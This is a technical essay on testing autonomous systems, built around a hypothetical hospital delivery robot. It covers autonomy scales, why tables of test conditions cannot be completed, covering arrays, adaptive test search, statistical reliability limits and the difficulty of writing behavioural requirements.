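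*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) rates the autonomy of AI agents on a scale that mixes stored responses with human involvement. The paper likens L0, no autonomy, to hard-coding a task, but L3 depends on when the agent hands control back to a person. Controller A could therefore be rated L0 because its designers hard-coded its responses, or much higher because it works without supervision.

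In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) proposes a way for observers to estimate a system's level of autonomy without knowing anything about its design. They would compare its actions with a table of human behaviour. The score is the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose a porter would go north, east and east, and the robot goes east, east and north. Deleting the porter's first move and adding a move north at the end makes the sequences match. If each change counts as 1, the score is 2, which corresponds to level 2 out of 5. A robot that moved exactly like the porter would score 0 and get the lowest level, even if nobody was controlling it.

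The proposal is theoretical and its scoring could change, but no change to the scoring would let observers distinguish Controller B from a robot that looks up the same moves in a table.

| Scale | Human involvement | Difficulty | How the system arrives at its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Yes | No | No |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Yes, for each of four functions | No | No |
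| SAE J3016 | Yes | Partly, through limits on where and when the system may drive | No |
| Clough | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| ALFUS | Yes, on one axis | Yes, on two axes | Partly, through measures of planning |
| European space standard | Yes, mainly at the lower levels | No | Yes, between E3 and E4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

### Same level, different tests

Controllers A and B both run without supervision and call a porter only when they cannot continue, which puts both at about level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But about a dozen tests from the table are enough for Controller A, while Controller B needs tests with many arrangements of beds and a way to judge each route.

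*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the level of autonomy from its scope. One vacuum cleaner in the paper only crosses a room and avoids obstacles. Another also schedules its cleaning so that it does not disturb its owner. Both could work without help, but the second has greater scope, so a tester also has to test its schedules.

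Conversely, Controller B needs many of the same tests at different levels. The tester can use the same arrangements of beds and check the routes in the same way whether the controller suggests a route to a porter or drives the robot itself. Only some tests depend on the level. At level 5 the robot must not move before the nurse approves, and at level 6 it must stay put if a veto arrives in time. Requirements-based testing suits these tests well because each pairs a condition with a response. The level also affects how much evidence the hospital needs about the routes. A porter can ignore a suggested route across a wet floor, but at level 7 the robot sets off before anyone can reject the route.

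### Arguments for and against levels

Levels of autonomy can help people allocate responsibility, which also helps testers. If a car at level 2 begins to drift out of its lane, the driver is supposed to notice. At level 3, the car has to recognise when it needs help and ask in time, so testers must check that it does both. At level 4, it has to be able to reach a safe stop without help.

Regulators can also attach rules to levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites SAE J3016 as an example of a scale that regulation can build on. The framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues for AI agents and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher levels. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers might then focus on testing long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and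 on testing when and how agents at levels 2 and 3 ask for feedback.

Levels of autonomy can also give people a shared vocabulary, but only if they use the same scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales for AI agents, including one that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. On that scale, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3, while on the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user is a "collaborator" at level 2 and a "consultant" at level 3. Aviation also has several competing scales, and *Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020) calls the phrase "levels of autonomy" unsound.

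The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department abandon levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together, and that they imply a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. The board wanted designers to specify which tasks the operator and the computer each do, and how this changes during a mission. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presents the board's alternative framework as background to the department's research on autonomy.

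The board was mainly concerned with design. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) argues from a tester's point of view that the level of autonomy is "not the relevant metric" for how hard testing will be. Partial autonomy often requires more complicated teamwork between people and machines. Tate goes further and claims that a system that works with people in real time needs a more sophisticated assurance case (a structured argument that the system is dependable enough to use) than a fully autonomous one.

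The veto at level 6 shows why this is plausible. Testers would have to find out whether nurses notice the proposed route, understand it and respond in time, and whether they still pay attention after approving a hundred good routes. If the robot drives without asking, testers don't need to answer these questions, but no nurse can catch a bad route, so the hospital needs stronger evidence that the routes are good. Full autonomy may therefore simplify the argument without reducing the amount of testing.

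### What makes behaviour hard to predict

Instead of defining autonomy, Tate lists five attributes that make a system's behaviour unpredictable. All of them could arise with a delivery robot.

| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| Too many possible states to test | The floor has about 10³⁰ arrangements of blocked cells |
| Responses that do not change smoothly | Moving one bed changes the robot's first move from south to north |
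| Lack of transparency | A neural network chooses the moves, and nobody can work out why |
| Behaviour that changes over time | The robot learns which corridors are usually busy |
| Emergent behaviour | Two robots meet in a corridor two cells wide, step aside into the same row, and keep doing so |

A single robot running Controller B has only the first two attributes. Its search is easy to follow, and it does not learn. Controller A's response also changes abruptly, when a cell has been blocked for 60 seconds, but the tester can find that threshold in its table. The tester does not know in advance which beds matter for Controller B.

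Tate traces these attributes to seven capabilities: perception, reasoning, planning, choosing, learning, self-organising behaviour and teamwork with people. Run-time solving accounts for only some of these capabilities. For example, a robot with a simple table could still mistake a shadow for a bed. Tate says autonomous systems without the five attributes pose no new problems for assurance. If so, a tester can treat Controller A like any other software, however long it works unsupervised.

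### Layers built for certification

Fisher and colleagues designed their own classification to help regulators and engineers certify autonomous systems. It divides a system's decisions into three layers, and the researchers illustrate each with an example from flying:

- the reactions layer handles low-level control, like an autopilot;
- the rules layer follows explicit descriptions of required behaviour, like the rules of the air;
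- the principles layer deals with unusual situations in which the rules do not prescribe what to do or the system may have to break them, as a pilot does with good airmanship.

In the delivery robot, the reactions layer would keep the wheels turning at the right speed. The rules layer might keep it out of operating theatres. The principles layer would have to decide whether the robot could enter one to avoid blocking an escape route during a fire.

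Separating the layers lets engineers verify each one with different methods. It also helps them check why a system did something. For example, a tester who records only that a car exceeded the speed limit cannot tell whether the car had the wrong limit stored or whether speeding was the only way to avoid an accident.

The layers do not separate solvers from tables, because controller B could treat a ban on entering operating theatres as a constraint on its search, and designers could write the principles layer as a fixed list of priorities. But the layers do help a tester see where expected results can come from. For reactions, engineers can specify limits on speed or error. For rules, the tester can use the text of the rule if it is precise enough. For principles, somebody first has to decide what matters most. Fisher and colleagues describe a drone that is about to crash and can hit either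 a parked car or the pile of rubbish next to it. If regulators require it to minimise the cost of repairs, a tester can fail a drone that hits the car.

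## Why the table of conditions cannot be completed, and what a sample of it shows

A precise requirement lets a tester fail a drone in one particular crash, but the tester still has to choose which crashes to simulate. Controller A's table makes this choice easy. For Controller B, a counting argument suggests that nobody could complete such a table:

- any cell on the floor can affect the correct move, so a complete table needs a row for every map;
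- there are too many maps for anyone to write out or test;
- testers have no rule for sorting the maps into a manageable number of groups that behave alike;
- without such a rule, a pass on one map does not guarantee a pass on any other.

If the argument holds, testers can try the robot on only a sample of the maps, and they need some other reason to trust it on the rest.

### Counting the maps

Suppose the robot is in the south-west corner and its destination is in the north-east corner. Each of the other 98 cells is free or blocked, which gives 2⁹⁸ maps, or about 3.2 × 10²⁹. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 10¹⁶ years. Leaving cells out of the table to shorten it would not work, because every cell is on the only route in at least one map.

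Most of these maps would never occur in a working hospital. If the hospital guaranteed that no more than ten cells would be blocked, only about 1.6 × 10¹³ maps would remain, and the same computer could test them all in six months. Such a guarantee is a good answer to the counting argument, but only in narrow cases. If up to 20 cells could be blocked, the tests would take about 14 million years. Even with the limit of ten, testing every combination of start and destination on these maps would take nearly 5,000 years.

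Beds also move during a journey. Controller B chooses each move from the current map alone, but whether the robot arrives depends on how the map changes. If one of the 98 cells changes at each of ten moves, every starting map has 98¹⁰ possible sequences of changes, or about 8 × 10¹⁹. Suppose a row of beds has a gap at each end, and somebody always closes whichever gap the robot approaches and opens the other. The robot never delivers the medicine, even though every route the controller computes is a shortest route.

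People and other robots make the problem harder because they react. A porter may pull a trolley aside only if the robot keeps coming, so the tester cannot write down the porter's movements beforehand and needs a model of the porter instead. In *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems*, Scheidt (2016) likewise argues that statistical analysis of an autonomous system in adversarial conditions is not valid without an accurate model of how the adversary thinks.

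### Grouping maps that behave alike

Perhaps testers could group Controller B's maps, as the designers of Controller A grouped its conditions into six rows. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, call the assumption behind any such grouping a "uniformity hypothesis". Testers who treat two situations as equivalent assume that the robot will behave the same in both, or at least that it will fail in both or in neither.

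One rule for shortest routes gives the expected result for about 2.4 × 10²⁴ maps. Going from corner to corner takes at least 18 moves, so the path along the southern and eastern edges is a shortest route whenever it is clear. That path uses 17 of the 98 cells other than the two corners. The remaining 81 can be free or blocked in any combination and the correct length is still 18, so the rule covers 2⁸¹ maps.

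But this rule covers only correct answers, not the program's behavior. Suppose the program has memory for a list of only 50 blocked cells and ignores any more. Controller B would pass on maps with up to 50 beds, but might plan a route through the 51st. The program would treat these maps differently even though they are equivalent as problems. Somebody has to examine the program itself to know that it treats equivalent maps alike.

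Symmetry is another possible rule. Turning or reflecting the floor, along with the start and destination, does not change the length of the shortest route. But a square has only eight symmetries, so this reduces the number of problems by a factor of eight at most. Symmetry also does not always preserve the route itself. If a single bed stands directly between the robot and its destination, passing it on the north side is as quick as passing it on the south side. The map looks the same upside down, but Controller B always picks the north side because it checks that direction first.

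Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, used symmetry to test a drone's obstacle-avoidance software. They ran 2,716 simulations of one straight flight past two randomly placed obstacles, and used most of them to train a small neural network to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle. To test a different flight, they shifted and rotated part of it to line up with the original, used the network to pick out dangerous obstacle arrangements, and moved those arrangements back for a full simulation. The drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 42% of the selected tests, compared with about 10% for the random generator that had produced the training data.

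The network's predictions transferred better to some flights than to others. Shrinah and colleagues point out that a drone's response may also depend on its speed, its heading and what it did on the previous leg, so the same arrangement of obstacles can lead to different behaviour. They used symmetry to choose which tests to run, and still ran each chosen test in the simulator. A wrong prediction therefore wasted a simulation, but it could have hidden a crash if they had used symmetry to skip tests.

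### Testing every pair of cells

Combinatorial testing makes a weaker assumption, that a failure depends on only a few factors at once. If a program fails whenever two particular cells are both blocked, the tester does not need every map, only one map with both cells blocked. A set of tests in which every pair of factors takes every combination of values is called a covering array. Five tests are enough for four cells:

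| Test | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | free | free | free |
| 2 | free | bed | bed | bed |
| 3 | bed | free | bed | bed |
| 4 | bed | bed | free | bed |
| 5 | bed | bed | bed | free |

Whichever two cells the tester picks, some test has both free, some test has both blocked, and two others have one of each.

The number of tests grows remarkably slowly. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for k factors with two values each. It is the smallest N for which

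k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Nine tests can cover C(8, 5) = 56 cells, which is too few for the robot's floor. Ten tests can cover C(9, 5) = 126, so ten are enough for all 98 cells.

*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* describes how to construct such a set. Each cell is free in the first test and blocked in five of the other nine, and no two cells have the same pattern. Any two cells have ten blocked entries between them across only nine tests, so at least one test has both blocked. Their patterns differ but both have five blocked entries, so some test has the first blocked and the second free, and another has the reverse.

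These are poor tests of a route planner. Half of the entries are blocked, and because the first map is empty, the other nine have about 54 beds each. If those beds were scattered at random, both cells next to the robot would be blocked on about 31% of the maps, and the same is true of the destination. About half the maps would have no route for that reason alone, and many others would have a barrier between the robot and the destination. The correct response on most of the maps is to call a porter, so the ten tests mostly check the same response.

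Testers could cover larger combinations. According to Hiess and Kampel, analyses of failure reports have found that combinations of at most four to six input parameters cause most software failures, depending on the use. This is a good reason to test combinations of that size for the robot's settings, such as battery level, load, speed limit and floor type. It is a weaker reason to do so for individual cells, because a row of beds that separates the western half of the floor from the eastern half takes at least ten beds, and removing any one may open a route. Covering every combination of ten cells would take at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, and most of those maps would be just as crowded.

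The usual remedy is to choose better factors. Shrinah and colleagues used a random generator that first chose broad features of each scene, such as how far an obstacle stuck out into the flight path and how wide the gap between obstacles was, and then picked exact sizes and positions. For the hospital, testers might vary the number of beds, the width of the narrowest gap and the length of the detour. They would get far more maps with interesting routes, but they would have to assume that these are the features that matter.

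### Estimating the results between tests

Engineers test tyres in a small number of combinations of temperature, road surface and speed, rather than in all of them. They use design of experiments, a branch of statistics, to choose those combinations and to estimate performance in the conditions between them. If a tyre grips well at 10 and 20 degrees, it will almost certainly grip well at 15.

Tate and Sparrow list four conditions that must hold for this to work:

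- testers know which factors are important;
- there are not too many important factors;
- performance changes smoothly between the tested points;
- testers know in advance where performance might change rapidly.

They argue that these conditions will not generally all hold for autonomous systems. Engineers understand the physics of tyres well, but have no comparable theory for predicting which inputs will matter to autonomous software.

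A small change in costs can show why smoothness fails. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to avoid busy areas, so it changes Controller B to minimise a route's total cost instead of its number of moves. Entering a quiet cell costs 1, and entering a busy cell costs w. The northern corridor takes 12 moves, five of them into busy cells, so it costs 7 + 5w. The southern corridor takes 16 moves, all into quiet cells, so it costs 16.

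| Cost of a busy cell (w) | Northern corridor | Southern corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 12.00 | 16.00 | north |
| 1.79 | 15.95 | 16.00 | north |
| 1.81 | 16.05 | 16.00 | south |
| 3.00 | 22.00 | 16.00 | south |

When w passes 1.8, the robot switches to the other side of the building. The cost of the best route rises steadily to 16 and then stays there, with no jump at the switch, so a tester could estimate it quite well from a few measurements. The tester cannot do the same for anything that depends on which corridor the robot takes. If the southern corridor has a steep ramp that the map does not show, tests at w = 1.0 and w = 1.79 would both go well but reveal nothing about what happens at 1.81.

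*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a similar jump in the behaviour of a simulated vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a point beyond some obstacles and return before its fuel ran out. With one obstacle at position 0.80 on the paper's scale, the vehicle hit it. With the obstacle at 0.79, the vehicle had room to avoid it, but calculated that the way round was too long for its remaining fuel and stopped trying to reach the point.

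Design of experiments can still help test the robot. Tate says testers cannot rely on it alone, but counts it among the useful older methods. It suits quantities that change smoothly, such as the robot's stopping distance at different loads and speeds.

### Looking for the tests that matter

Testers can run only a sample of the conditions, but they can choose it carefully. Tate and Sparrow recommend tools that look for areas of potential concern and use earlier results to choose later tests. In 2018 they knew of several such tools in development, but none had become standard.

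*Situation coverage* starts with a list of what a robot might encounter. In an example for a driverless car, Alexander and colleagues let roads leave a junction in any of four directions, which gives 15 possible junction shapes. They combine these with four types of road user (cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians) to make a grid of 60 boxes. The tester ticks a box when the car has dealt with that road user at that type of junction. It is better to tick boxes after watching each run than to assume the meeting will happen, because the car and a lorry may both be on the map and never meet.

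The table of conditions does not depend on the system's requirements, so it can expose situations that the requirements left out. One example is a delivery robot whose developers never thought of snow. Tests of every requirement and every line of code could all pass without revealing the omission, but a list of weather conditions would normally include snow.

A full grid is still weak evidence. Alexander and colleagues imagine a car that turns across a junction without allowing for the extra space and time a lorry needs. It might collide with a lorry only if they approach from certain directions at certain speeds. The grid includes neither direction nor speed, so a tester could tick all 60 boxes and miss the fault. Alexander and colleagues say a measure of situation coverage needs a theory to justify its boxes, based for example on what has caused trouble for similar robots, and they recommend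 using it alongside other measures.

Another approach is to look for the jumps themselves. Mullins and colleagues developed a tool called RAPT, which searches for pairs of similar scenarios with very different results. The tester chooses what can vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and how to score each run. The tool simulates an initial random batch, then gives each possible new scenario a priority:

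priority = (spread of nearby results)ᵍ × (distance to nearby tests)ᵛ

The tester adjusts the powers g and v. A high spread means neighbouring tests had different outcomes, so there may be a boundary between them. A large distance means the region has had little testing. The tool runs the scenarios with the highest priority, updates its estimates and repeats. At the end, it reports pairs of close neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary. For the delivery robot, such a pair could be two maps that differ by one bed, where the robot arrives on one and drives in circles on the other.

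Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, measured how well the search works on artificial problems with known boundaries. With two variables, it covered the boundaries in fewer than 1,000 tests. With three, it needed more than 10,000 tests to cover 90% of them, though the other methods had covered only about half as much by then. As Mullins added irrelevant variables, the basic search became no better than spreading the tests out evenly. An improved version, which estimates how much each variable matters, largely avoided this problem. Even so, the tool is unlikely to be able to search 98 cells directly, so the tester would first have to describe each map with a handful of numbers.

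Randomness blurs the boundaries. In the underwater simulations, ocean currents and navigation errors could make the same scenario succeed on one run and fail on the next. When the boundaries were wide enough, the search again did no better than an even spread. Mullins and colleagues got clearer results from measurements such as distance from the target than from pass or fail. These measurements also helped them tell bad navigation from bad decisions, since a vehicle with a faulty position estimate may make the same sensible plan every time and still miss.

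Scheidt suggests concentrating on emergencies that leave no time for a human to step in. In criticality-based testing, the tester estimates how long each fault would take to cause a mission failure and how long a person would need to deal with it. The tests cover every fault that would cause a failure before a person could prevent it, if a solution exists. They would include a motor stuck at full speed three metres from a staircase if the robot has a brake that its software could apply. They would not include a fault that occurs while the bed is parked, because the robot can wait for a porter. In one example, 4.17 seconds of testing covered every combination of failures that could cause a catastrophe within one second.

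His presentation also compares how much of a test space different methods explored. Criticality-based testing explored 6% and random sampling 13%. Covering all combinations of two, three and four factors explored 3%, 6% and 13% respectively. These percentages measure how much of the space each method explored, not how many failures it found, so they do not show which method is best. A method that targets the dangerous cases should explore less. The weakness of criticality-based testing is that the tester has to know how quickly each fault becomes dangerous before running the tests, and nobody may know this for an unexpected fault.

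### What recent searches have found

Searches of this sort find faults in planners. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. They found 80 possible changes between driving situations in its code, such as from following a lane to turning at traffic lights. They combined the ones their simulator could reproduce with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. Their program then varied the scenarios, keeping those in which the car came closest to colliding, coming to a halt or failing to complete its journey.

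In 20,635 tests, the program found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which the researchers traced to 15 causes. They wrote fixes for four of these, and the problems disappeared. Although the search was guided by the code, the tests fully covered only 63% of the decisions in the planning code.

Knowing how a planner selects a path can make a search much easier. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) exploits a drone planner's preference for headings close to the goal direction. The first obstacle blocks the direct path, and the preference leads the drone to follow the obstacle's edge. A second obstacle, at right angles to the first and 1.75 times as long, stops the drone from swinging wide afterwards. These two obstacles are enough to force the drone into an S-shaped path close to both. Random placement would rarely produce this arrangement.

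Results like these show that a system can fail, but not how often it will, because the failure rate depends on how the tests are chosen. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two driving planners based on neural networks, which failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in the generated scenarios than in the original ones. A rival method typically moved the other vehicle more than twice as far from its original path as the paper's method did, and one of the planners failed in 58% of the rival method's scenarios, compared with 9% of the originals.

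### What a run of successes proves

To estimate how often the robot will fail in use, the tester has to choose journeys differently, by drawing them at random from the ones it will really make. Suppose it completes n such journeys without a failure. If its true chance of failure on each journey is p, and the journeys are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

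(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 journeys without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails on fewer than about one journey in 1,000.

The number of possible maps does not appear in this calculation. A random sample of 3,000 journeys gives the same limit whether there are 60,000 possible conditions or 10²⁹, just as an opinion poll does not need more people in a larger country. This is the best reply to the counting argument, because it shows that testers can learn how often the robot fails without completing the table or even grouping its rows.

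Testers need a great many tests to show that failures are extremely rare. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), so after t hours without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that λ is below about 3/t. To show that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, they would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one robot or 340 years for a thousand robots running day and night.

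Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion about software for aircraft and other life-critical uses. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

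They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. For one experimental program, they extrapolated that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each independently fail once in 100,000 hours, they will fail together only about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. To prove that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the system for as long as before.

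Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. The route planner in Controller B, by itself, may be one. Suppose it plans a route once a minute in use, and a computer can run and check one plan in a thousandth of a second. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour means about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per plan, so the tester needs around 1.8 × 10¹¹ plans without a failure. That would take one processor nearly six years, but a thousand processors could do it in about two days. The computer would have to judge each route automatically, and the simulated maps would have to match the real ones extremely closely. The test would also leave out the robot's sensors, brakes and wheels.

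The numbers are much less encouraging for a whole vehicle on real roads. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) calculated how far driverless taxis would have to travel to show that they match New York's human drivers, who had about one critical crash per 134 million miles. For 95% confidence, the taxis would need to travel about 401 million miles, roughly three times as far, without a critical crash.

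According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Alexander and colleagues say that testing alone cannot support a claim of fewer than one dangerous software failure in 10,000 hours, but that it can contribute to stronger claims when combined with other evidence.

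### When the conditions of use change

Even the modest claims assume that the journeys are independent, and 3,000 trips past the same parked beds on the same afternoon are not. If the planner uses random numbers, or the system is a language-model agent, the tester has to repeat runs on each map to estimate how often the system fails there. Koopman and Wagner note that a randomised planner in a real vehicle can make it practically impossible to repeat a test exactly. The claims also assume that the robot stays the same. If somebody updates its software or it learns from experience, the earlier successes are results for a different system.

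The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests resemble future use. Suppose the robot always gets stuck when a bed blocks the corridor by the lifts, which happens on one journey in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 random journeys would include no such case, and the tester would then correctly report a failure rate below one in 1,000. A year later, the hospital starts storing beds in that corridor, and the robot finds it blocked on one journey in 20. Its failure rate is now 5%, about 50 times the limit that the tester reported, although its code has not changed.

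With a larger sample of 100,000 journeys, the tester would probably have found this fault but could still have missed others in rarer situations. Situation coverage and searches are more useful here because they can include a blocked lift corridor no matter how rarely it occurs. The hospital can also record where the robot encounters beds and compare those places with the maps used in the tests. If the pattern changes, the hospital should stop relying on the old failure rate until testers have drawn a new sample.

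## Why requirements for behaviour come out too narrow or too broad

A tester with a good sample of maps still needs to know what the robot must do on each one. The table specifies this for Controller A, but the hospital has to write requirements for Controller B without listing the moves. Engineers who attempt this for autonomous systems often write requirements that are too detailed to be complete or too vague to test.

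### A robot arm and a tool

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a team of systems engineers who want a robot arm to avoid the objects around it while it grasps a tool.

The engineers may write detailed rules, such as that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool. The tool is an object, so no arm can obey both rules. If the engineers instead forbid contact only with objects on a reference list, the list cannot include everything that might turn up, and an arm that knocks over an unlisted coffee cup still meets its requirements. Detailed rules can also specify so much of the arm's behaviour that they leave no decisions to the designer of its autonomy.

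The engineers may instead strike out every requirement that looks "untestable" or "not specific enough". Only the most general requirements remain, and the designer cannot tell from them what the arm needs to do.

The Department of Defense attributes these failures partly to requirements writers who lack expertise in autonomy. It also points out that people leave many assumptions unstated when they write for other people. A technician told to fetch a tool "without touching anything" will understand that the tool is an exception, but the designer of a robotic arm has to put that exception into the software.

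*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey in which developers described the autonomous components they had worked on. For 63% of 51 components, the requirements were as detailed as those for the non-autonomous parts. Teams used natural language more than twice as often as a formal notation. Many of these components may have been closer to Controller A than to Controller B, since 35% used explicit rules and only 22% used planning. The unanswered questions in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) still include what top-level autonomy requirements for spacecraft should look like.

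### The dilemma, premise by premise

The robot arm example suggests that requirements for behaviour will be incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. Such requirements either prescribe responses to particular conditions or state a general result. Writers who prescribe responses cannot foresee every condition, and their rules may conflict. If they state a general result instead, testers cannot check it.

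Requirements can also fall between these two options. *Modeling Requirements of Autonomous System* (Magnusson, Diep and colleagues, 2018) places them on a range from a high-level objective to a table of rules. Military buyers already use something in between, the performance specification. *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021) distinguishes this from a detail specification, which fixes how to build something. A performance specification gives the required result and the criteria for checking it but leaves the method open.

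Engineers usually can't foresee every situation, but they can choose what happens when they miss one. Instead of listing the objects that the arm must avoid, they can list those it may touch. An unlisted cup in the way then stops the arm, which is inconvenient but causes no damage. "The arm shall touch nothing except the tool it is to grasp" also removes the contradiction between forbidding all contact and requiring the arm to grasp a tool. But if the tool is lying on a bench, the gripper may need to brush against the bench. The engineers then have to add another exception, and each exception can create a new loophole.

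Writers can also add requirements as they learn. According to *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), teams build a first version of an agent, watch it and revise the requirements. This helps with unforeseen conditions, but a team that revises a requirement to fit what the agent does can't then use it to show that the agent is wrong, just as a tester who takes expected results from the code can't use them to find faults in that code.

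Conflicts are easier to find than gaps, because engineers can look for them in the requirements themselves. Magnusson and colleagues recommend checking, for every pair of goals, whether a system could satisfy both. Their example is an office delivery rover with six high-level goals, which make 15 pairs. But checking pairs can miss conflicts among three or more requirements. Suppose the hospital robot must deliver to a ward 60 metres away, arrive within 100 seconds and never exceed 0.5 metres per second. It could satisfy any two of these requirements but not all three, because the journey takes at least 120 seconds at that speed.

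Deciding whether one run met a requirement is a different task from showing that every run will, and the premise that nobody can test a general result rests on confusing the two. If the robot must reach its destination without touching anything, a tester who watches a journey can easily decide whether it did. Showing that it always will is hard, but that is also true of a detailed rule that applies in many situations. Testers still need values for words like "safely" and "promptly" to judge even a single run.

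How precise a requirement needs to be also depends on its purpose. Middleton gives the example of a requirement that a system detect 95% of expected threats for the next ten years. This can work as a statement of what the buyer needs if another document defines those threats, but a developer's contract should name the exact threats.

### Requirements that something must never happen

Many requirements for solvers are bans, such as "the robot shall never enter an operating theatre". A ban can apply on every map without prescribing any moves, so it avoids the problem of listing conditions. However, it is hard to show that a system obeys a ban. The Department of Defense observes that it is far easier to prove that something exists than to prove that it does not, and that this makes safety especially difficult to establish.

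The requirement that the robot be able to climb the ramp to the pharmacy is easier to test than the ban on entering operating theatres. One successful climb proves the ability, at least for that load and floor surface. One visit to an operating theatre would show that the robot breaks the ban, but a run of journeys without a visit only limits how often it is likely to do so. Only an exhaustive test or a mathematical proof could cover every journey.

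"The robot shall always arrive within five minutes" is as hard to establish as a requirement that uses "never", because both cover every journey. "The robot shall eventually arrive" is even harder to test, since a robot that has been waiting for three hours might still arrive. A deadline at least allows a tester to fail a robot that is late.

A robot can obey bans by never leaving its charger, so bans need other requirements beside them. A ban should also concern something the robot controls. A stationary robot would violate "The robot shall never collide with anyone" if somebody walked into it. "The robot shall never start moving into a cell that its sensors report as occupied" is fairer, but a robot could meet it and still run into somebody its sensors missed, so the hospital would need a separate requirement for the sensors.

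### Correct code for an inadequate algorithm

Even precise requirements can specify the wrong thing. The algorithm that sends the robot back and forth between two cells can be coded correctly and still be inadequate, a distinction that Scheidt and Piatko draw in the framework by Tate and colleagues.

A standard definition from requirements engineering helps to locate the mistake. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, writes it as

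K, S ⊢ R

where K is knowledge about the environment, S is the specification of the system and R is the set of requirements. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by proof from K and S together. K and S must also be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction.

Let R be "the robot reaches its destination whenever a route exists", and let S be "always move to the free neighbouring cell closest to the destination". If K includes the fact that the floor is empty, R follows from K and S, because each move brings the robot one cell closer. If beds may block cells, R no longer follows. Tests that compare the code with S will pass in both cases.

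Breadth-first search is a better S, but it still depends on K. It finds a route on any map, but the robot may never arrive if the map is wrong or if people keep moving beds into its path. A tester who sees only the robot's movements may not be able to tell whether the map, the algorithm or the code is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends explicit requirements for testability, partly to help with diagnosis. The hospital could require the robot to record the map, costs and route behind every plan.

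Scheidt and Piatko want separate measures for whether a system performs its task, how well and under what conditions. For their driverless lorry, they propose checking that it stops within a set distance of a red light, comparing its predicted and actual arrival times, and allowing it to drive only with tyre pressures between 50 and 60 psi. A lorry that obeyed every light but always arrived a day later than predicted would do badly on the second check, even if its code implemented the route planner faithfully.

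Components that passed their tests separately can still fail when combined. A delivery drone might have one component that locates it accurately and another that plans routes around trees and wires. The drone could still hit a moving car, because neither component was required to avoid one.

### Two maps that cover all the code

Code coverage cannot close this gap. Controller B's search program makes six kinds of yes-or-no decision:

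- whether any numbered cells remain to explore;
- whether the cell it is exploring is the destination;
- whether a neighbouring cell is off the floor;
- whether that neighbour is blocked;
- whether that neighbour already has a number;
- whether the route, as the program traces it back from the destination, has reached the robot.

On the small floor with two beds in column 3, every decision evaluates to both true and false except the one about remaining cells. A third bed in column 3 closes the gap, so the search runs out of cells and that decision takes its other value. The two maps together therefore exercise every branch of the program. They also achieve MC/DC, because each decision contains a single condition.

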